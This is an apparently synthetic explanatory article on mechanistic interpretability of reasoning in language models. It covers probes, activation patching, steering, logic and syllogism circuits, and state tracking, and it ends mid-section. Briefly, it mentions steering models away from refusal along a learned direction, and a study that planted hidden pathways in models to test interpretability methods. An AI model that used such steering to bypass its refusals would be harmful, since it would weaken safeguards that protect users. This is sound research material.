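# Mechanistic interpretability of reasoning in language models: how they represent logical structure, track state and register errors

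## How researchers look for reasoning inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain such a network's behavior by its internal representations and computations. It is needed because engineers design the learning process but do not specify what the model learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

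Researchers look for reasoning inside language models because a right answer reveals little about how the model got there. A model that solves a logic puzzle may have combined the premises, or it may have matched the wording to similar puzzles in its training data. To tell the difference, researchers have asked whether the model represents the structure of a logical problem (which rule applies, and to which fact), whether it tracks the current state of a situation that changes as the text goes on, and whether anything inside it differs between a wrong step and a right one. In each case, it is easier to show that the model contains the information than to show that it uses the information to produce its answer. Most of the methods below exist because people kept treating evidence that the information was present as evidence that the model used it.

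### From a prompt to the next word

Before a language model processes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, has 12 layers, and Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model with about 7 billion adjustable parameters, has 28.

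A layer adds to the vectors it receives and does not replace them. If h is the vector at one token position, then, leaving out some rescaling,

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output.

At any depth, a token's vector equals its original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can remove or replace what one component added and leave the rest in place.

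The attention part of a layer consists of many attention heads, which carry information between positions. At every position, each head computes three smaller vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the current position. In the example, a head's query at "in" might match the key at "Tower", and the head would then copy information about the landmark to the end of the sentence. The feed-forward layer (often called an MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. Researchers have linked it to the recall of facts, such as the city a landmark is in.

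After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits determines how much more probable one token is than the other. If "Paris" scores 15 and "Rome" scores 11, "Paris" is about 55 times as probable (e¹⁵⁻¹¹ = e⁴ ≈ 55). The model emits a token, software appends it to the text, and the procedure starts again. When a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, known as a chain of thought, it repeats this cycle for every token.

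None of the numbers along the way comes with a label.

### Probes: is the information there?

The simplest way to attach a label is to use a probe. For example, to find out whether the hidden state at the last word of a landmark's name already contains the landmark's country, researchers can run the model on many landmarks, record that hidden state each time, and train a small classifier to predict the country from it. They then test the classifier on landmarks it has not seen. The classifier is usually a linear probe, which computes only a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state plus a constant, and converts the result into a prediction. The language model stays fixed throughout.

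Whether the probe's score of 87.8% is good depends on what it is compared with. Belinkov (2021) raises this question in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method. Probes do surprisingly well even on networks with random weights, so a random network is one useful baseline. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed another, in which they shuffled the labels so that the probe could succeed only by memorising. They subtracted its score on the shuffled task from its score on the real one and called the difference selectivity. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and more complex probes low selectivity, which suggests that a complex probe may itself compute part of what its user credits to the model. The control works best for properties of single words. Belinkov finds it less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences, which include most of what matters in reasoning.

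Besides accuracy, researchers can measure how well a probe ranks cases. A probe that looks for errors typically outputs a number for each case, higher when an error seems more likely. Researchers usually summarize its performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen wrong case above a randomly chosen right one. For a small set, the AUROC can be calculated by counting pairs. Suppose three wrong steps score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two right steps score 0.6 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of a wrong and a right step, the wrong step scores higher in all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect detector gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that right cases tend to score above wrong ones. The AUROC does not determine what score should trigger an alarm. If one step in a hundred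 is wrong, a detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because there are so many more right steps than wrong ones.

The main difficulty with probes is that they can accurately detect information the model never uses. Suppose a hidden state had just two numbers, and the rest of the network multiplied the second by zero. If the second number were 1 for French landmarks and 0 for Italian ones, a probe could identify the country perfectly, even though that number had no effect on the output. Real hidden states have room for a lot of unused information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy demonstrated the problem in 2021 by training models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states.

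A failed probe also proves little, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot read. Barez and colleagues conclude that probes are most useful for generating hypotheses that other methods can test. Detection is the exception, because a safety monitor needs a signal that reliably accompanies the problem, and it matters little whether the model's later layers use that signal.

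### Patching and ablation: does the model use it?

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change something inside the model and watch the output. The standard technique is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026), a project to make interpretability methods accessible to non-experts, explains with two prompts and three runs. Researchers first run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which gives "Paris", and save the hidden states. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". Finally, they run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the hidden state at one chosen layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", the saved state carried information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the rest of the model used it.

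Some invented numbers show how to measure the movement. Let the logit difference be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". It is 4 in the Eiffel Tower run (the clean run, in the jargon), −4 in the Colosseum run (the corrupted run) and 2 in the patched run. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, use a normalised version:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 6/8 = 75%.

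The patch has restored 75% of the effect. A score of 0% would mean it had changed nothing, and 100% would mean it had fully reproduced the clean run's preference. Researchers repeat the measurement at every layer and position to map where the deciding information is located at each layer.

The logit difference can give a false positive. If a patch merely breaks the model so that "Paris" and "Rome" get equal scores, the patched difference is 0 and the formula gives (0 + 4)/8 = 50% restored, although nothing has been restored. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of this and advise checking the individual logits as well. They still trust the logit difference most among the common measures. Plain accuracy is worse for exploration because many components each contribute a little, and accuracy changes only for the one that happens to flip the answer.

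The parts of the model that patching can find depend on the choice of the second prompt. If the second prompt replaces the Colosseum with the Louvre, patching locates the parts that handle the landmark. If it instead translates the sentence into Italian, patching locates the parts that handle the language and may miss those that recall the city.

Ablation needs no second prompt. Researchers remove a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset, then check whether performance drops. Using the average is slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. But with either method, a drop in performance doesn't show what the component does. It may identify the landmark, detect that the text is in English, or detect that the sentence states a fact, and removing it would hurt performance in much the same way.

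Researchers can patch in two directions. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") tests whether the clean ones were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that these tests are not symmetric. If a component C fires only when A and B are both intact, damaging either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, and damaging either has no effect because the other is still intact.

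Real models have such stand-ins. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that when they disabled certain heads in GPT-2 small that copy a person's name to the output, "backup" heads copied it instead. According to a later study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, such compensation recovers about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head can look less than a third as important as it is.

An ordinary patch also leaves the route of an effect unclear, because every later component reads from the changed residual stream. If patching head A changes the answer, A may have affected the answer directly or only through a later head B. Path patching separates the two cases by sending A's altered output to one chosen recipient while all the others receive the original. It gives the most detailed picture of how information travels, but it takes many more runs because a model has far more paths than components.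 Researchers therefore usually start by patching whole hidden states and leave path patching for last.

### Steering

Steering changes hidden states while the model writes, without borrowing them from another run. The researcher picks a direction v in the space of hidden states and adds a multiple of it:

new h = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A common recipe for v is to average the hidden states over examples with a behaviour, average them over examples without it, and subtract. Arditi and colleagues obtained a direction for refusal in this way in 2024, from requests that chat models decline and requests that they fulfil, and could push the models towards refusing or away from it.

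Researchers can also remove a direction to test whether the model uses the property a probe finds. They subtract from h its component along w, the direction the probe reads, so that this probe can no longer find the property, and then check how the output changes. Elazar and colleagues named this procedure amnesic probing in 2021. A clear drop in performance is evidence that the model used the property, though the drop can mislead if the subtraction also removed some other property. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that the model didn't use the property, because a second copy of the information may survive elsewhere.

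Steering a model along a direction in its activations can control a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it. Steering can also disturb several properties at once, and Barez and colleagues note that a direction found with one model or set of prompts may fail on another. They treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the behaviour.

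### Right answers by a wrong route

Patching and steering often put a model in a state it could not have reached by itself, although both methods assume that it could have. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a geometric example. Suppose that the natural hidden states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. The same group measured this displacement in practice for three common kinds of intervention, including adding a difference between averages.

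Displacement is harmless if later layers ignore the direction in which the hidden state has moved. Grant and colleagues also constructed a case where it does harm, using a tiny network with three internal units that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Class-A inputs activate the first or second unit, and class-B inputs activate none. When the experimenters add the average difference between the classes to a class-B input, the network answers "A" with a score as high as a genuine class-A input can get. But the only active unit is the third, which no natural input activates. Anyone who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that they had found how the network recognises class A.

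In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways of this kind in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. The worst results came from a method that searches for any direction producing the expected answer when swapped between runs. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100% of this method's successes got most of their effect from the planted pathway when that pathway showed up as unusual activity in single units. Measuring how far the altered hidden state lay from natural ones did not help. On the same task, two such distance measures had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, because the misleading interventions tended to be closer to the natural states.

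Those pathways had been deliberately added to the models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, when they barred the search method from the direction it would normally use, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task were possible cases. Their check can miss a pathway in which every unit stays within its range but the combination is unusual, so the low figures don't rule out such pathways. Still, the risk seems greatest when an optimiser is used to find a direction that works, and smaller when complete hidden states are swapped between two similar prompts, although the swap still combines natural hidden states from two runs in a new way.

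### When does a set of components count as a circuit?

Researchers usually look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. The components may be attention heads and feed-forward layers, or finer units called sparse features, whose influences on one another researchers draw as attribution graphs. A proposed circuit has to pass tests of necessity and sufficiency. To test necessity, researchers disable the circuit and check that the behaviour suffers. To test sufficiency, they replace all activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted run and check that the behaviour survives.

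Passing only the necessity test or only the sufficiency test means little. A component that the model needs to process English is necessary for solving logic puzzles in English, but that does not make it a logic circuit, so Barez and colleagues also want evidence that an intervention leaves unrelated behaviours unchanged. Sufficiency also means little without a limit on size, since the whole model is sufficient for everything it does. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest weighing performance against size, so that recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components counts for more than recovering 90% with 10%.

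Their toy example of the phrase "Nobel Peace Prize" shows how a single successful patch can make part of a circuit look like the whole. One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Copying the neuron's clean output into a corrupted run restores "Prize", so the neuron looks sufficient. But that output already contains the result of the head's work. If everything except the neuron is corrupted and the neuron computes from the input it then receives, the model no longer produces "Prize". Tests on real models seldom give such clear results. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

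### Why the tasks are so small

Patching requires prompts that differ in only one respect, and ordinary mathematics problems vary too much in wording and content to supply them. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning in models from Google and Mistral, argues that tasks requiring only copying teach nothing about reasoning, while free-form word problems offer no systematic way to change one thing at a time. As a compromise, it uses a template with five true-or-false variables. One version states that A or B implies C, that D implies E, that A and D are true and that B is false, and asks for the value of C. Changing the letter in the question from C to E also changes the relevant rule, the relevant fact and the first word of the correct proof.

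To study state tracking, Li and colleagues used the even simpler task of predicting the order of a few objects after a series of rearrangements. They chose it because Barrington proved in 1986 that many other problems, including evaluating true-or-false expressions and simulating simple machines that move between a fixed number of states, can be rewritten as rearrangements of five or more objects. The proof is about the problems themselves, so it does not guarantee that a model following a story about people and boxes uses the same method as a model trained on rearrangements.

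Controlled experiments have a narrow scope. A patching result holds for the kind of prompt that produced it, and the model may use different components for a different template. Most methods for finding circuits also explain the choice of only one token, while a chain of thought can run to thousands. Barez and colleagues list computations that unfold over many tokens among the unsolved problems.

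## Propositional logic: finding the rule, then the fact, then the answer

Propositional logic deals with statements that are either true or false, and with the words that join them, such as "and", "or", "not" and "implies". In *A Implies B*, Guan Zhe Hong and colleagues at Purdue University and Google used propositional logic problems to trace how three open models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, get from a question to the first word of an answer. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

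In the example from the previous section, A or B implies C, D implies E, A and D are true, B is false, and the question is whether C is true. The prompt begins with a few solved problems that show the model how to answer, with the shortest possible proof followed by the result. A correct answer starts with "A is true", cites the rule "A or B implies C" and concludes that C is true.

### The first word of the proof

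Nearly all of the analysis concerns one token, the "A" that opens the proof. To write it, the model must find the rule that ends in C, look up the facts about A and B, and choose the one that makes "A or B" true. It must do this before writing anything, whereas later words of the proof can build on earlier ones. When the models failed on an "or" problem, their proof always started with the wrong letter.

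Asking for E instead of C changes which rule and fact the model must use, so the proof should start with "D" instead of "A". Hong and colleagues ran the model on the question about C, replaced one attention head's output with that head's output on the question about E, and measured how far the logits moved from "A" towards "D". A score of 0 means no movement and 1 means a complete switch.

They kept D true in every test problem. If D were false, A would be the only true fact, and the model could name it without using the rules.

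Only a few attention heads scored high. The feed-forward layers mostly scored below 0.1, except for the first, which the researchers regard as part of how the model encodes each token.

### Four families of attention heads

In Gemma-2-9B, the important heads fall into four families, which act roughly in sequence between layers 19 and 30. Hong's team patched each head's query, keys and values separately to distinguish where the head attends from what it copies.

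The process starts at the letter C in the question, where rule-locating heads find the rule. One of them, head 11 of layer 19, puts over 85% of its attention on the C at the end of "A or B implies C", not counting attention to the solved examples. Patching its query vector has a large effect, as expected if the head uses the letter in the question to look something up. The researchers also reversed the order of the two rules, which moves each rule without changing the answer, and copied the rules' key vectors from the reordered prompt into the original one. This should lead a rule-locating head to the wrong rule, and altering these heads' keys did the most damage.

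The proof begins a few tokens later, after "Answer:", so the rule-moving heads carry the information there. At the colon, head 6 of layer 23 puts about half of its attention on the letter in the question, around five times as much as on the next token. Patching the head's values has a large effect, but patching its query or keys has little. The head therefore attends to the same place whatever the question is, and only the content it copies changes.

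Fact-processing heads come next. One of them, head 12 of layer 26, gives about 60% of its attention at the colon to the sentence with the relevant fact, "A is true". When the researchers made A false and B true, so that the proof should open with "B", the fact-processing heads had the strongest effect on the answer.

The decision heads come last. One of them, head 9 in layer 30, puts about 80% of its attention on a single token, the letter that should open the proof, at least when the model answers correctly. In a test on Mistral-7B, swapping the truth values of A and B affected the decision heads through their queries and hardly at all through their keys. This suggests that they use information the fact-processing heads have already moved to the colon and don't read the truth values themselves.

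### Are thirteen heads enough?

The four families in Gemma-2-9B contain 13 heads in total. To test whether these are sufficient, Hong and colleagues asked about C but froze the attention heads at the values they have when the question is about E. They then unfroze chosen heads and measured how strongly the model preferred "A" to "D", as a fraction of its usual preference.

| Heads allowed to respond to the real question | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
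|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

A value of 1 is the model's normal preference for the right answer, and 0 is no preference. With every head frozen, the value is −1 because the model now answers the other question, and prefers "D" as strongly as it would normally prefer "A". Letting the 13 heads respond brings the preference back to 94% of normal. If the rule-locating heads stay frozen, letting the other families respond has almost no effect, and the model still answers the question about E. Without the fact-processing heads, the value is 0.17, so Gemma is close to undecided.

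The 13 heads are enough to switch the model between two answers once it has processed the rules and facts. The two prompts are identical up to the letter in the question, so everything the model computes while reading the rules and facts is the same in both runs and stays intact. The feed-forward layers also kept running normally. The result therefore doesn't show that the 13 heads do the reasoning alone. Hong's team deliberately defines the circuit narrowly, as the part that responds to the question, and calls the verification of reasoning circuits a major open problem.

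### Does the model wait for the question?

According to *A Implies B*, the models' main circuit becomes active only after the question has named a variable, although the prompt gives enough information to infer that C is true as soon as "A is true" appears. After writing "A is true" in their answer, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B have to cite the rule, and to do so they use the same rule-locating and decision heads again at new positions.

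Comparing the questions about C and E can't establish laziness on its own. The two runs are identical until the letter in the question, so the comparison can't reveal any deductions the model made earlier. The experiments that swapped the truth values are better evidence, because the change reached the answer through heads at the colon, after the question, that read the facts. The model therefore chooses a fact late, though it may still draw some conclusions early and never use them.

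For contrast, Hong's team trained small transformers only on such problems, with slightly longer chains of rules. The smallest model that reliably solved every test problem had three layers with three attention heads each, and no feed-forward layers. It has too few layers to carry out four separate steps as Gemma does, because each step that depends on the previous one needs another layer.

In the small model, the second layer produces a signal that indicates to the third whether the question is about the simple chain, like "D implies E", or the one with "and" or "or". The researchers estimated the signal by averaging over questions about the simple chain. When they subtracted it during such questions, the model consistently opened its proof with the correct letter for the other chain. Adding it during questions about the other chain had only part of the expected effect. The third layer put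 over 95% of its attention on the letter in the question, as it does for the simple chain, but the model failed to name the right letter in more than 90% of cases.

For questions about the chain with "and" or "or", the small model narrows down the facts before it selects the rule. A probe on the second layer's output always picked a true variable when the rule contained "or" and a false one when it contained "and", but that variable could belong to the wrong rule. The third layer makes the final selection.

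Hong's team describes these small models as not lazy, since a partial answer is available before the last layer. However, the probes all read positions at or after the letter in the question. They show that the small model mixes its steps together, but not whether it starts before the question arrives. There is some evidence that it does no unnecessary work. When the question was about the chain with "and" or "or", no probe could recover the answer for the simple chain with more than 33% accuracy.

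### What the 27-billion-parameter model adds

Gemma-2-27B has the same four families of heads, but they work less strictly in sequence. Several of its fact-processing heads bypass the decision heads and affect the output directly, which rarely happens in the 9B model.

It also has heads that respond to the words "and" and "or". When A is true and B is false, the proof should begin with "A" if the rule is "A or B implies C", but with "B" if the rule is "A and B implies C", because B being false prevents any conclusion about C. Hong and colleagues changed this one word and looked for heads that moved the answer from one letter to the other. The clearest were heads 13 and 31 of layer 23, which attend to the relevant rule, particularly its "and" or "or", and pass information to the decision heads.

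The researchers studied the 27B model on both "and" and "or" problems, but studied the two smaller models only on "or" problems because their accuracy on "and" was lower. The smaller models therefore did not have to distinguish the two words. Because the models differed in task as well as size, the comparison does not establish that larger models acquire extra logical machinery. The analysis of the 27B model was also less thorough because the researchers lacked the computing power for a fuller one.

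### Eleven rules instead of one

These results all come from a single template built on implication. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 types of logical rule, including double negation ("not not A" is the same as A) and De Morgan's laws ("not both A and B" is the same as "not A or not B"). A one-step problem might state that A is true and B is false, define C as "not A or not B", and ask for C. In a two-step problem, the model must first work out an intermediate value and then combine it with another variable.

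Chen's team tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which had to answer "True" or "False" without writing out any reasoning. The team built 20,000 pairs of problems, and in almost all of them changing a fact reverses the answer. They wrote each pair in two layouts, one with the facts first and one with the logical expression first.

They first ablated the attention and feed-forward outputs for one part of the prompt at one layer at a time, replacing them with an average over the whole prompt. In all four models, removing the facts did the most damage in the early layers, removing the expression did the most in the middle layers, and removing the final query did the most in the late layers.

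Some of this follows from how language models are built. The answer comes from the last position, so the information has to reach the end of the prompt by the last layers. A more informative result is that the facts mattered at earlier layers than the expression even when the expression came first in the text, so the order of the stages does not simply copy the order of the words.

#### Where the information collects

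Chen and colleagues got more detail by patching single tokens. In the facts-first layout, three kinds of token produced most of the effect: the truth values in the early layers, the last token of the expression in the middle layers, and the last token of the query in the late layers. Other tokens, including the logical operators, had almost no effect. The early peak is unsurprising, because the truth value is the word that differs between the two prompts, so patching it in an early layer is nearly the same as restoring the original text. The later peaks show that information about a whole clause gathers at its last token.

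The truth values still matter after the information has moved on. In the middle layers, the effect shifts from the truth value to tokens that refer to its variable, which suggests that the model is attaching the value to the name. The same problem, known as binding, arises in stories about objects in boxes. Chen's team describes this shift as universal across its models, although it was weak in Llama and negligible in Mistral.

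Patching a truth value in the late layers also still affected the answer, so some part of the model must still have been reading it there. The effect was larger in two-step problems. It also tended to be larger for types of rule that were harder for a model than others with the same number of steps, with an average correlation of 0.45. The model may return to the original facts when it has not passed everything forward in one go. The correlation cannot confirm this, and it doesn't show whether going back to the facts helps.

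The researchers sorted attention heads into three roles by their attention patterns. Splitting heads attend to the commas between clauses, transmission heads gather information within a clause, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to the truth values. When they disabled 64 fact-retrieval heads in Qwen3-14B, using prompts with the facts first, the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one fell by 0.74. Disabling 64 heads outside the three groups raised it by 0.04.

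That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team assigned roles only to heads already ranked near the top for how much disabling them hurt performance. The comparison heads came from outside this selection, so they were likely to matter less regardless of role. In Llama, disabling any of the three groups lowered accuracy to about the same level, and in Mistral disabling even the comparison heads hurt performance considerably. The division of labour is therefore convincing only for the two Qwen3 models.

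#### Only the problems the models got right

Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs in which the model solved both problems. With the facts first, this left about 75% of the pairs for the Qwen3 models, 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. With the expression first, it left about 53% for the Qwen3 models, 37% for Llama and 40% for Mistral.

Random guessing would get both problems right in 25% of pairs. The Llama and Mistral samples may therefore contain many lucky guesses, which could be one reason their results are less clear.

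The selection also means that the findings describe successful reasoning but don't explain failures. With the facts first, Qwen3-14B solved all of the De Morgan problems but only 54% of those based on a contradiction ("A and not A"). Hong's team also leaves error analysis for later work, even though Mistral-7B got 30% of the "or" questions wrong. Both studies also use very short problems, and models fail in other ways on longer chains of reasoning.

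### Is logical form separate from plausibility?

Single letters have no meaning beyond the problem, so a model has no prior beliefs about whether A implies C. Most arguments in ordinary language involve things the model has read about. If a model represents logical form separately from content, it should treat an argument about cats the same way as one about letters, whether or not the conclusion is believable.

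Researchers have mostly studied this with syllogisms, arguments in which two premises about categories lead to a conclusion. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) the premises "All A are B" and "All B are C" and the unfinished conclusion "Therefore, all A are". The model succeeds if it gives C a higher score than B.

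The circuit they found is rather different from the one in Gemma. In the early layers, some heads raise the score for B, because the prompt already contains "All A are B" and the model tends to continue a repeated phrase in the same way. Other heads detect that B has occurred twice. Head 10 of layer 11 then lowers the score for B, and later heads carry C to the end of the prompt. The model thus corrects its initial tendency towards B, whereas Kim and colleagues remark that a human expert would apply a rule of inference. The model can solve this problem by discounting a term that has already appeared twice, without representing what makes the argument valid.

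When the terms were letters, the circuit was both necessary and sufficient, and it still worked after changes such as replacing "all ... are" with "each ... is". Kim's team then used real words, with true premises in one set (men are humans, humans are mortal) and false premises in the other (pilots are people, people are blond). Disabling the circuit hurt performance on both sets, but the circuit alone restored normal performance only when the premises were true.

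Kim's team concludes that knowledge about the world contaminates the logical circuit. The failed sufficiency test shows only that heads outside the circuit help with false premises, not that they interfere. A second experiment tests the conclusion more directly by replacing the subject of the argument (men, or pilots), which should not affect the choice between the other two terms. On average, the preference for the right answer did not change in arguments about letters but fell by 0.66 logits in arguments with real words, although the size of the drop varied widely between examples. The meaning of the words therefore affects a choice that should depend only on the argument's form.

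The circuit does not cover syllogisms in general either. Kim and colleagues tested 15 valid forms, and the model got at least 60% right on only four. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for those four, but neither necessary nor sufficient for some of the others, where accuracy was below 10%. Pythia and Llama models with around 0.4 to 1 billion parameters similarly suppressed the repeated term.

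#### Two directions that overlap

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied the same question in ten newer models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families. The models had to judge whether a syllogism was valid. The argument "all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, therefore some dogs are cats" is valid even though its conclusion is false. Other syllogisms in the test had a true conclusion that did not follow from the premises.

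Answering without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B got 100% of the valid arguments right when the conclusion was plausible and only 60.9% when it was implausible. For invalid arguments the pattern was reversed, with 98.0% right when the conclusion was implausible and 67.5% when it was plausible. Psychologists call this kind of bias a content effect, and people show it too. To measure it, the researchers averaged the two gaps:

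((100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)) / 2 ≈ 35 percentage points.

A model that judged only the form would score 0.

They then looked for the source of the bias in the hidden states at the last token before the verdict. They computed a validity direction as the difference between the average state for arguments the model called valid and the average for those it called invalid. They computed a plausibility direction the same way from a separate task, in which the model judged whether single statements were true. Adding or subtracting either direction in late layers reversed nearly all of the judgements used to compute it.

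Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, validity and plausibility had a similarity of 0.48 to 0.64. As a check, the researchers compared validity with two other yes-or-no distinctions, including whether a request is harmful. Those similarities ranged from −0.17 to 0.13, so the overlap between validity and plausibility is not just a general direction for a positive answer.

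Steering with the plausibility direction changed the models' judgments of validity, and steering with the validity direction changed their judgments of truth. Across models and prompts, greater overlap between the two directions went with a larger content effect. These models therefore seem to have a distinct representation of logical form, but one that is only partly separate from plausibility.

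However, some of the overlap may come from the vocabulary of the answers rather than the judgements behind them. The steering works in late layers, close to where the model chooses between words such as "valid" and "true", and these words are closer in meaning to each other than either is to "harmless".

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate validity from truth. They subtracted the average hidden state in the truth task from the average in the validity task, then added a multiple of the difference to the model's hidden states while it judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 35 to 7 percentage points, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made nearly as many mistakes as before, spread more evenly. In Qwen3-14B, the same method reduced the content effect from 21 to 4 points and raised accuracy from 86.5% to 96.7%. In *Mitigating Content Effects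 on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), Valentino and colleagues also reported that steering reduced content effects and improved accuracy on syllogisms.

Having the models write out a chain of thought also reduced the content effect, from 35 to 10 percentage points in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21 to 1 in Qwen3-14B. Yet across the ten models, the two directions overlapped about as much with a chain of thought as without one, so something other than reduced overlap must account for most of the improvement. Bertolazzi's team examined only the last token before the verdict, so the change may happen earlier, while the model is writing out its steps.

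## Shuffled objects: how trained transformers compose a sequence of changes

The facts in a logic puzzle stay fixed while the model looks for the ones it needs. In a chess game, a computer program or a story, each new line can change the situation, and a question about the end depends on all the changes together. The simplest version of this problem is a shell game. Someone shuffles a row of objects several times, and the model has to give the final order. Suppose the objects A, B and C go through four shuffles:

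| Shuffle | What it does | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C |
| 1 | Swaps the first two objects | B A C |
| 2 | Swaps the last two | B C A |
| 3 | Swaps the first and the last | A C B |
| 4 | Moves the first object to the end | C B A |

Mathematicians call each rearrangement a permutation. Composing permutations means finding the single permutation that has the same effect as the series. Here, that permutation is a swap of the first and last objects. The six permutations of three objects form a set called S3, and the 120 permutations of five objects form S5.

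The same problem arises in more familiar settings. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the examples of five people who each hold a coin and trade in pairs, and of a program that swaps the entries of a list. They also prove that a list of chess moves, written as pairs of squares, can encode any series of shuffles of five pieces, so a model that could always work out the final board could also solve the shuffling problem.

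### Why the number of layers matters

A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but its number of layers limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. A 12-layer model has only 12 layers to work with, whether the prompt describes ten shuffles or ten thousand.

Complexity theorists study how many consecutive steps a problem requires by asking what circuits of simple logical gates can solve it. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest chain of gates. The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve at a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of steps. A smaller class, TC0, contains the problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input is. Gates in a TC0 circuit can take any number of inputs and check whether at least a certain number of them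 are on, which makes these circuits good at counting.

Barrington's proof, mentioned earlier, shows that composing shuffles of five objects is NC1-complete, meaning that the problem belongs to NC1 and every other problem in NC1 can be translated into it. If constant-depth circuits could compose any number of these shuffles, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Most researchers believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

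Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0. Composing shuffles of five objects is complete for the class NC1, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer can do it for sequences of every length. Any given model must then fail at some length, and longer sequences need more layers, though this does not rule out a 12-layer model handling 100 shuffles.

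State-space models, an alternative to transformers, seem designed to avoid this limit. They carry a vector from token to token and update it each time:

new state = A × old state + B × input,

where A and B are matrices. But to make training fast, common versions restrict A so that the whole series of updates can run in parallel. Merrill and colleagues proved that two common restrictions put these models in TC0 as well. In their experiments, neither transformers nor state-space models learned to compose five-object shuffles of growing length with a fixed number of layers, while an old-fashioned recurrent network did it with one layer. So did a state-space model once they let the full matrix A depend on the input.

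Shuffles of three objects are easier to compose than shuffles of five. Any order of three objects is a rotation of the original row, possibly with a swap. The final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even and on a count of rotations from 0 to 2, which runs forwards or backwards depending on the swaps. Both are forms of counting, so a circuit of constant depth can compose any number of shuffles of three objects.

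### Four possible algorithms

Li and colleagues describe four algorithms that a transformer might use for the shuffling task.

The sequential algorithm follows the table above. Each layer applies one more shuffle to the current order, so 100 shuffles take about 100 layers.

The parallel algorithm finds the answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence of changes is. It could use the two counts just described for three objects, but no such algorithm can exist for five objects unless TC0 and NC1 are the same.

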